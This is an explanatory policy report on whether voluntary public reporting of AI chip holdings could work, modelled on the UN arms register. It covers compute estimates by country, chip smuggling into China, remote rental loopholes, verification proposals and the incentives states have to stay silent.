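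In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until the final list takes effect, exporters of these technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Beijing will learn more from registration about what leaves China, but not how many chips are inside the country.

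An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 came much closer to requiring a declaration of holdings. It required owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power to the US government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union requires larger data centres to report their energy and water use to a European database every year, but not their AI chips.

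| Source of information | Who supplies it | What it covers | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD questionnaire | Companies that volunteer | Risk management, not hardware | Anyone |
| Company accounts | Listed companies | Mostly revenue and spending | Anyone |
| Customs statistics | Governments | Value of broad classes of chips and computers | Anyone |
| US chip licences | Exporters and data centres | Particular sales, buyers and uses | US government |
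| China's draft controls | Exporters | Listed AI technologies | Chinese government |
| EU data centre database | Data centre operators | Energy and water use | EU and national officials, with totals for the public |

US law generally keeps licence applications confidential, so other governments see little of the detailed data. Governments do sometimes ask each other for help. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said that the United States had asked his country to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips, Fortune (2025) reported. The request was meant to help Washington enforce its own controls, and Malaysia's neighbours and China would have learned nothing from it about American capacity.

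### How outsiders estimate the rest

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compiles several public estimates based on different evidence, so each can be partly checked against the others.

| Estimate | Main evidence | Coverage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Company revenue, prices, analysts' figures | The largest chip designers, with most of the world's capacity | Smaller designers, and where chips end up |
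| Chip owners | The sales estimates, plus known purchases | As above | The country where chips are, and who rents them |
| Chip imports | Customs records and domestic production | Shares for each country | Who owns or uses the chips |
| Data centres | Satellite images, permits, company statements | 86 sites, about 44% of world capacity | More than half of world capacity |

To estimate sales by Nvidia and its American rival AMD, Epoch AI starts with reported revenue, divides it among chip models and converts it into numbers of chips. Most of the 90% ranges span a factor of about two, so if the central estimate is a million chips, the true number probably lies between roughly 700,000 and 1.4 million. These figures are good enough to show which countries are far ahead, though an intelligence service might want something better.

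Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so its ownership figures don't show who uses the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But OpenAI and Anthropic use much of that hardware and own very little. The figures also don't show where the chips are, since an American company's chips may be in another country.

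The import estimates, which Epoch AI introduced in October 2026, track where AI chips go. They use Taiwan's customs records, which show the next destination of most advanced AI chips because Taiwan packages nearly all of them, as a Taiwanese news report explains (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Since 2022, about 72% of new computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself. China's share is about 18% when measured by number of chips, because so many of its chips are slow. In the first half of 2026, the American share of new capacity rose to 78%.

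Epoch AI describes how researchers find data centres through news reports, company announcements or satellite images, then use images and permits to estimate each site's power supply and, from that, its computing capacity. Cooling equipment helps with the estimate because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Researchers count the fans on the cooling units and measure the fans' diameter. They cannot see how fast the fans turn, and TechSpot reported that this alone can put an estimate of capacity off by a factor of two.

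When Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* came out in late 2025, the database covered 13 large American sites with about 15% of the world's capacity. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites, including some in China, with 44% of capacity. In November Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Satellite images don't depend on anyone's cooperation, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check on permits and company statements, which can't be relied on alone.

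China remains the hardest country to measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the US share of the performance of the supercomputers it tracked at about 75% and China's at 15%. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch AI's data on Chinese systems as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China discloses little. The 15% measures known supercomputers and the later 10% measures new chips, so the difference does not show that China's share fell by a third.

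These figures go out of date quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, even an accurate count of sales from a year ago would describe a market less than half the size of today's.

### How many chips smugglers took to China

The United States first restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Large-scale smuggling followed. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

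The estimate combines two methods. One adds up alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, discounts them for false or exaggerated claims, and scales up the result to account for undiscovered cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The first method gives a central estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000.

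Two of the alleged cases account for most of the documented total:

| Case | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | About 141,000 | US indictment of employees of the server maker |
| Megaspeed | About 111,000 | Gap between the chips a Singaporean cloud company imported and those found at its sites |
| All others | About 30,000 | Indictments, a plea deal and press investigations |
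| Total | About 282,000 | |

How much hardware reached China is unclear in both of the large cases. US prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China, but the indictment explicitly states that only $510 million worth arrived there, in April and May 2025. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 might be in China, in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not count. The figure for Hao Global, 1,776 H100s, is firmer because a plea deal supports it, and those chips are thought to have reached China.

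The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected, for which Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If investigators had found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 125,000 at an 80% detection rate and a million at 10%. The institute based its central guess of about 25% partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which is reasonable, but that research is weak evidence about chip smugglers.

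The combined range is also probably too narrow. Each method's 90% range spans a factor of nine or ten, but averaging the two reduces this to a factor of between five and six. That would be justified if the two methods' errors were unrelated, but both methods rely on some of the same cases and many of the same journalists.

By the institute's figures, the smuggled chips came on top of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents that China had acquired legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025.

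| Smuggled | China's total | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 19% |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 35% |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% |

These totals leave out the uncertainty in the 1.2 million figure, so the real range is wider. An estimate based only on official sales and Chinese production would understate China's capacity by between a fifth and more than half.

Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. A ChinaTalk analyst started from that figure and arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI borrowed much of its grey-market method from CNAS. If CNAS was wrong about how many chips a typical seller handles, all three estimates are off.

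*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports, based on data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. If that figure covers the power of whole sites, it is equivalent to roughly 1.1 million H100s, since each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment. Newer chips do more computation per watt, which would make the computing capacity higher. The total is above the central estimate for the end of 2025, but SemiAnalysis published its figure in December 2026, so it may include another year of smuggling.

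### When trade records disagree

Trade statistics can provide evidence of chip smuggling even when no smuggler is caught. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared the two countries' records and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

The direction of the gap matters because Chinese importers, who can legally sell the restricted chips inside China, had less reason to hide them than exporters in Malaysia did. But as with tanks, records can disagree for innocent reasons. Customs offices may classify the same machine differently, or one may record where a server was made and the other where it was going. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove it. Even if the records matched perfectly, they would not reveal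 servers that both sides had described as something else.

Government records can also expose individual networks. C4ADS (2026), a US research organisation, examined six months of these records and found a consistent pattern of chip movement. It counted only chips that the records mention explicitly, and believes its findings almost certainly understate the true amount.

The estimates from company sales and customs records are roughly consistent. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about 3% of world capacity and about a third of China's, which implies that China had about 9% of world capacity. Customs records since 2022 imply a share of about 10%. The two figures cover slightly different periods and come from the same institute, but they are based on different data, so their agreement makes a very large error in China's share less likely.

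### Chips that Chinese companies use abroad

Chinese companies can use AI chips without bringing them into China. Fortune (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the finished models back. Customers in China can also train models on chips abroad over the internet.

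For years, it was generally legal to rent Chinese companies remote access to chips they could not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian company could therefore buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese company that was not allowed to import them.

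When a Chinese customer uses a cloud company's chips in Malaysia, no transfer takes place in the register's sense, because the chips neither change owners nor move. Customs records show the chips arriving in Malaysia, satellite images show a data centre there, and ownership data list the chips under the cloud company. All of these records can be correct and still leave out the Chinese customer.

Epoch AI deliberately excluded rented chips from its smuggling estimates. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how Chinese companies use rented chips unless cloud companies identify their customers. Even cloud companies may not know who is using the chips if a customer rents through a shell company or resells the capacity.

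The November 2026 rule should give US officials a better idea of who is renting AI chips, since data centres above the threshold now have to investigate their customers and apply for licences. Smaller rentals could still escape notice. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres would have 7,000 in all, and each data centre would be below the threshold if it had no other restricted customers. Chips spread across separate sites are much less useful for training one large model, but they could run thousands of copies of a model that has already been trained.

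## What voluntary AI hardware reporting could be expected to achieve

Researchers have been proposing inventories of AI chips for several years, mostly as a way to enforce limits on AI. Few of the proposals resemble the UN register, which publishes figures in the hope of reassuring rivals. They are still useful here because they set out what states would have to declare, who could check the declarations and how a state might cheat.

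### From a chip directory to treaty verification

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a "chip owner directory" in which each AI chip would have a permanent ID and a recorded owner. Owners would update an entry when they sold a chip or it broke, and inspectors would check random samples. Shavit mainly wanted to help governments enforce rules on training runs, the weeks or months of computing that produce a new AI model. But Shavit also suggested that developers could report large training runs as a confidence-building measure between competitors. Even if only some governments and companies took part, Shavit argued, their openness would make rivals less uncertain and so less tempted to be reckless.

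That argument is close to the theory behind the register, but it is not an empirical finding. Shavit also conceded that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, some of which governments might never locate. The problem has grown since then. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the world's stock of advanced AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to their corporate owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million have no identifiable owner.

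*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which governments report where their AI data centres are and how many chips each one holds, and inspectors count a random sample. Scher and Thiergart rate a registry of owners and locations as highly feasible within a year, but they assume that governments are as determined to cooperate on AI as the United States was to respond to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The rating is therefore weak evidence of whether states without that determination would agree to a registry.

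Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for AI treaties and found a registry of chip locations in seven. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), recommends that states share information voluntarily before the agreement takes effect, so that each has a rough idea of the others' computing clusters. It also warns that the agreement could collapse if the United States and China could not verify that each other's declarations were complete.

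*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) contains the proposal most similar to the register, in which allied states would track AI chips and share limited, aggregated information about their data centres and large cloud computing jobs. This should be easier to arrange than an exchange between rivals, but there is less fear to reduce between allies.

### Objections to chip declarations

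A declaration covers only what a state chooses to declare. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore split verification into two tasks: checking that declared computing is what the state claims, and checking that no large-scale undeclared computing exists. They think six largely independent methods could eventually do both. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies) and could start soon, though nobody knows how well they would work. The other three rely on features built into chips or on devices attached to them, and a determined state could probably get round these methods until researchers make substantial progress.

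Other objections are political. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security to AI. It concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, have better prospects. It suggests that states keep the clusters that train such systems apart from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit the training clusters without learning about the military systems. Separate sites would also make hardware returns safer, although a rival would have to trust a state's account of what the closed sites were doing.

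Diplomacy between the United States and China has so far started with AI incidents rather than hardware reporting. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called for more transparency between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). But the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents, and the talks left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Later that month, the two countries agreed to set up an incident channel and a regular dialogue (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

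American and Chinese specialists expect slow progress. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular exchanges between technical experts, and leaving limits until gradual confidence-building has restored some trust. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that the first confidence-building measures will concern risks both governments already recognise, such as the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biology. A centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing considers mutual transparency about key strategic capabilities difficult in the near term. If the two governments see AI hardware as one of those capabilities, chip declarations will come late in the process.

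### How AI hardware compares with major weapons

| Feature | Major weapons | AI hardware | Effect on reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Five countries export about three-quarters | A handful of companies make the essential parts | Helps |
| Visibility | Ships are easy to spot, used artillery is not | Large sites are easy to spot, small ones are not | Helps for large sites |
| Sales records | Mostly held by governments | Company accounts, customs data, export filings | Helps |
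| Owners | Armed forces | Mostly private companies | Hurts |
| Use from another country | Rare | Common | Hurts |
| Useful life | Often decades | Newer chips soon dominate the stock | Hurts |
| What a count leaves out | Training, tactics, quality | Software, research skill, purpose | Hurts |

The supply chain for AI chips is even more concentrated than the arms trade. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. Complete reports from a few companies could therefore cover nearly all new AI chips, even if buyers disclosed nothing.

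Taiwan's role would be a serious problem for a UN scheme. China stayed out of the arms register for nine years because the United States reported its arms exports to Taiwan there. In a register of AI chips, Taiwan would be the main exporter, and the UN could not ask it for a report. Company reports could avoid this problem, since TSMC or Nvidia can publish where it ships chips without anyone deciding whether Taiwan is a state.

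Large sites are hard to hide because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one in the sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. These results come from a single analysis with very few small sites, and an intelligence agency might do better.

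Returns are easier to check when they cover hardware that outsiders can already observe, but they are also less informative. If the United States declared the approximate size of its largest data centres, the declaration would reassure hardly anyone, because outsiders can already estimate how large the centres are.

Private ownership adds a step that the register did not require. A defence ministry knows roughly how many tanks it has imported, but a government may have no list of the chips its companies own. It would have to require those companies to report, even if its own participation in the scheme were voluntary. The United States had such a rule for very large clusters and revoked it in January 2025.

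Counts of chips also go out of date faster than counts of weapons. A tank that a country imported in 1993 may still be in service, so old returns help a reader estimate today's arsenal. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a new type of AI chip makes up a large fraction of the world's computing capacity somewhat more than a year after it enters production. A ten-year total of chip returns would come mostly from the last two or three years, and owners may have scrapped much of the older hardware it included.

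An up-to-date chip count would still be a poor guide to what a country's AI can do. If one developer needs a third as much computing as another to train an equally capable model, it can do with 200,000 chips what its rival does with 600,000. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that leading developers had become reluctant to reveal even basic details such as a model's design and the computing used to train it, which makes their efficiency hard to estimate.

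### An invented case: 500,000 chips at home and 200,000 abroad

Suppose state A accurately reports having 500,000 AI chips on its territory, all of them used by its own companies. A's companies also rent 200,000 chips over the internet from a cloud company in state C, which has 300,000 chips in all. For simplicity, all the chips are H100s.

| | Chips in the country | Chips its companies use |
|---|---|---|
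| State A | 500,000 | 700,000 |
| State C | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 800,000 | 800,000 |

A's return leaves out 200,000 of the 700,000 chips its companies use, or 29%, because those chips are rented and located in C. Nobody has lied, and if C also reports, the two returns add up to the right total. Asking states to report the chips they use instead could cause double counting unless every state did it. If A counted by use and C by location, the total would be a million, 200,000 more than exist.

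A's rival, state B, could end up worse informed than before. Suppose B's intelligence service had estimated that A's companies had access to between 450,000 and 900,000 chips, with a best guess of 640,000, which was only 60,000 too low. If B's officials now accept A's official figure of 500,000 instead, they will be 200,000 too low. If they later discover the rental, they may conclude that A deceived them, although A answered the question on the form.

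Inspectors in A would find all 500,000 chips where they should be, and satellites would show ordinary data centres in both countries. Only the cloud company's customer records could reveal who was using the other 200,000 chips, and even those might name only a shell company. If A were China, American officials could learn of the rental through the US rule of November 2026, because the rental is far above the licensing threshold, but other governments would not see the paperwork.

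Rented chips are also less useful to A in a crisis, because C could cut off access within hours, while A controls the chips at home. B's planners should therefore not simply add the two figures, and a good form would list them separately.

Delay could mislead B even more than the rental. If the return gave A's stock on 31 December and reached the UN on 31 May, and if that stock doubled every nine months, A would by then have

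500,000 × 2^(5/9) ≈ 735,000 chips at home

so the published figure would be about 235,000 too low before anyone counted the rented chips. Doubling every nine months is the recent growth rate of new capacity worldwide, and a particular country's stock may grow more slowly.

A form that recorded only the number of chips would be even less informative, because 500,000 of Nvidia's slower H20s are equivalent to only about 75,000 H100s.

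### Which states would gain by staying silent

China has the strongest reason not to report. If it truthfully reported its total, American officials could subtract the chips it had bought legally or made itself to work out how many had been smuggled in, which would help them tighten export controls. The report would also confirm how far behind China was, and its government might prefer to leave rivals unsure of that. French inspections in 1932 would similarly have shown how low British stocks were.

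Countries that chips are smuggled through might also choose not to report. Malaysia's customs records already disagree with China's. If Malaysia reported its onward shipments in detail, readers could compare them with China's imports and ask about companies that Malaysian officials may not have investigated.

The United States risks less by publishing a national total, because so much about its data centres is already public. It might leave out chips that its military and intelligence agencies use, and readers would have trouble noticing. It could also decide, as it did in 2025, not to collect the figures at all.

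Most other countries have few AI chips and no particular reason to keep them secret, but they have no strong reason to report them. Some may also dislike the idea of a register. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai complains that US chip licensing draws small buyers around the world into an American regulatory network. A government that agrees might see a chip register as an extension of that network, because the register would depend heavily on data from American companies.

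If China did not report, other countries would notice, because so few have large stocks of AI hardware. But its silence would prove little about the size of its stock, since China would have reasons to withhold its figures whether they were higher or lower than US officials believed.

### Whether openness could speed up the race

A developer may fear that disclosure will help its competitors. In 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data but kept the right to redact anything that was not public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

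A House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the committee could not have the unredacted report. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

Coe and Vaynman's model describes the same trade-off between states. The evidence that would have best supported METR's conclusions was also, according to Anthropic, the most useful to competitors. Outsiders can't tell how much competitors would have gained, and a company also has commercial reasons for secrecy. This was one company's decision about research data, so it provides little direct evidence of whether a government would publish a chip count.

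A chip count is easier to publish partly because it reveals less. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and it estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI to do research. A rival government that saw only Anthropic's chip count could not have known this.

Even chip figures could encourage a race, though. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that if developers reveal how much computing went into a model, rivals can work out how much they need to invest to match it. National totals are less specific, but ministers could use them in the same way. Official returns showing how far ahead the United States is might reassure Americans but also give Chinese officials a target and a good argument for a bigger budget.

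This effect would probably be small at first, because both governments can already read similar estimates and are spending heavily. It could be larger if a return contained a surprise, such as a Chinese total twice what Washington expected. No study has measured how governments react to published chip figures, so this is a judgement based on their incentives.

Secrecy can also make a race worse. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on war games about AI competition, argues that people who rely on public information probably misunderstand what developers are doing. It suggests requiring transparency at least towards government officials. States could exchange chip figures confidentially, as European states do with some military data, which would keep the figures out of election campaigns. But journalists and researchers, who uncovered many of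 the known errors in arms returns, could not check the chip figures.

### What to expect for each function

The estimates below are for a voluntary, public, annual reporting scheme with no inspections, much like the UN register. The last column shows how strongly the evidence supports each estimate.

| Function | Expected result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wide participation | Fewer than half of UN members in a typical year | High |
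| Coverage of open trade | Most of it if the United States reports, at most about a quarter if it does not | Medium |
| Exposure of secret transfers | A few leads from figures that disagree | High |
| Reduced misperception | Slight, and least where rivals are most uncertain | Medium |
| Restraint in buying | No detectable effect | High |
| Preparation for binding rules | Useful definitions and practice | Medium |

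Low participation in the long run is the easiest outcome to predict. After more than 30 years, about 75 states a year report to the register, and even parties to the Arms Trade Treaty often fail to file the reports it legally requires. Most countries would have even less to report about AI chips than about weapons. Participation could well be higher at first, since nil returns take little effort and governments like to appear open, but the register's nil returns mostly disappeared within 20 years.

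Coverage would depend almost entirely on decisions by the US government, which have changed with the president, and low participation by other countries would matter much less. If the United States reported the chips installed on its territory, its return alone could cover about 72% of the capacity added since 2022. Without that return, complete returns from every other country would cover at most 28%, unless companies also reported their sales.

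Smugglers and the governments that tolerate them will not declare illegal shipments. Comparing two countries' returns might occasionally reveal a gap, but customs records already allow that comparison every month. Small hidden sites would be harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state works to hide them.

Reports could correct some mistaken beliefs about middle-sized AI powers, whose data centres get less attention than those in the United States and China. For example, a government in Asia or the Gulf could show that a much-publicised project had installed 20,000 chips rather than the 200,000 its neighbours had read about. Reports would probably do little to change American beliefs about China. Outside estimates of China's chip stock are uncertain enough that an accurate report would help, but Beijing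 has reasons not to submit one, and Washington would have reasons to doubt it.

Restraint in purchasing is the least likely benefit of voluntary reporting. No government is known to have cancelled a weapons order because of a report submitted to the UN register. Reporting is even less likely to restrain purchases of AI chips, because companies buy most of them to make money and keep up with competitors. Microsoft, for example, would not order fewer chips because a UN database showed that France had bought fewer than expected. The reports could reassure a government enough to drop a subsidy, but subsidies fund only part of the spending.

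The most realistic benefit of voluntary reporting is practice for binding rules. The Arms Trade Treaty made the register's categories legal minimums, and a chip register could likewise settle what counts as an AI chip, how to convert between chip types and who reports a rented cluster. It would also give inspectors a list of reported chips to start from. But the treaty took effect 23 years after the General Assembly created the register, and states might need rules on AI much sooner. The treaty is also a single precedent, and it doesn't show that reporting made governments any more willing to accept limits.

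### Changes that would improve the odds

The best-supported change is to let governments reuse reports they already have. The tick box on the Arms Trade Treaty's form helped returns to the register recover from their low point. Similar sources exist for AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that American exporters file shipment details electronically before a controlled chip leaves the country. The United States also requires certain approved foreign data centres to keep inventories and report twice a year. Officials could compile national totals from these records without another round of questionnaires, though they would first have to address the confidentiality of the originals.

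Reports from sellers would add the most coverage. Saudi Arabia never reported its arms imports, but exporters' reports made many of them public, and the chip industry has fewer big sellers than the arms trade. Coverage would weaken further along the supply chain. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a few large distributors supply many small resellers scattered around the world, and that US export filings add up shipments without showing what a site still has. Seller reports would therefore show how many chips went to Malaysia much more reliably than how many stayed there.

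The form should also have separate columns for where chips are, who owns them and who uses them. In the hypothetical case, A could then have declared 500,000 chips at home and 200,000 rented, and C could have listed the same 200,000 as leased to A. Avellar and Grunewald rate audits of the capacity that cloud companies provide to customers as moderately effective, but nobody yet uses such audits to enforce export controls. Separate columns would not reveal a customer hiding behind a shell company.

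Checks on declared chips could be cheap if inspectors chose them at random. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips and 5% of them are missing. The chance that a random sample of 60 includes at least one missing chip is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

The site would have to produce the exact chips the inspectors named. Inspectors would also need to test the chips, because in the Supermicro case, according to the US indictment, smugglers set up dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to fool inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but intrusive, and paperwork checks as having low effectiveness. They are more hopeful about measuring how long a chip takes to answer a signal from servers at known locations, which would show roughly where it is without a visit. These ratings are expert judgements, not results of trials. Sampling declared chips would also not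 reveal a site that a state had never declared.

Sellers' figures could partly fill that gap. If companies reported shipping 600,000 chips to a country that declared 500,000, someone could ask about the other 100,000. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that export controls cannot by themselves detect chips diverted through third countries, or stop a buyer from getting the same capacity through cloud services or by pooling weaker chips. Seller reports would also miss capacity obtained in these ways.

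Someone would also have to ask questions about the reports, and no UN body does this for the register. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that transparency does not guarantee accountability, and that disclosure is more likely to achieve something if there is a plan for analysing the information and acting on it. There is little direct evidence that such a body would help, though Ukraine's entry for Kenya became useful only once people with other evidence examined it.

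An analysis body could also require states to say when they have left something out. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A government could similarly mark its return as excluding military sites, so that readers would at least know the total was incomplete.
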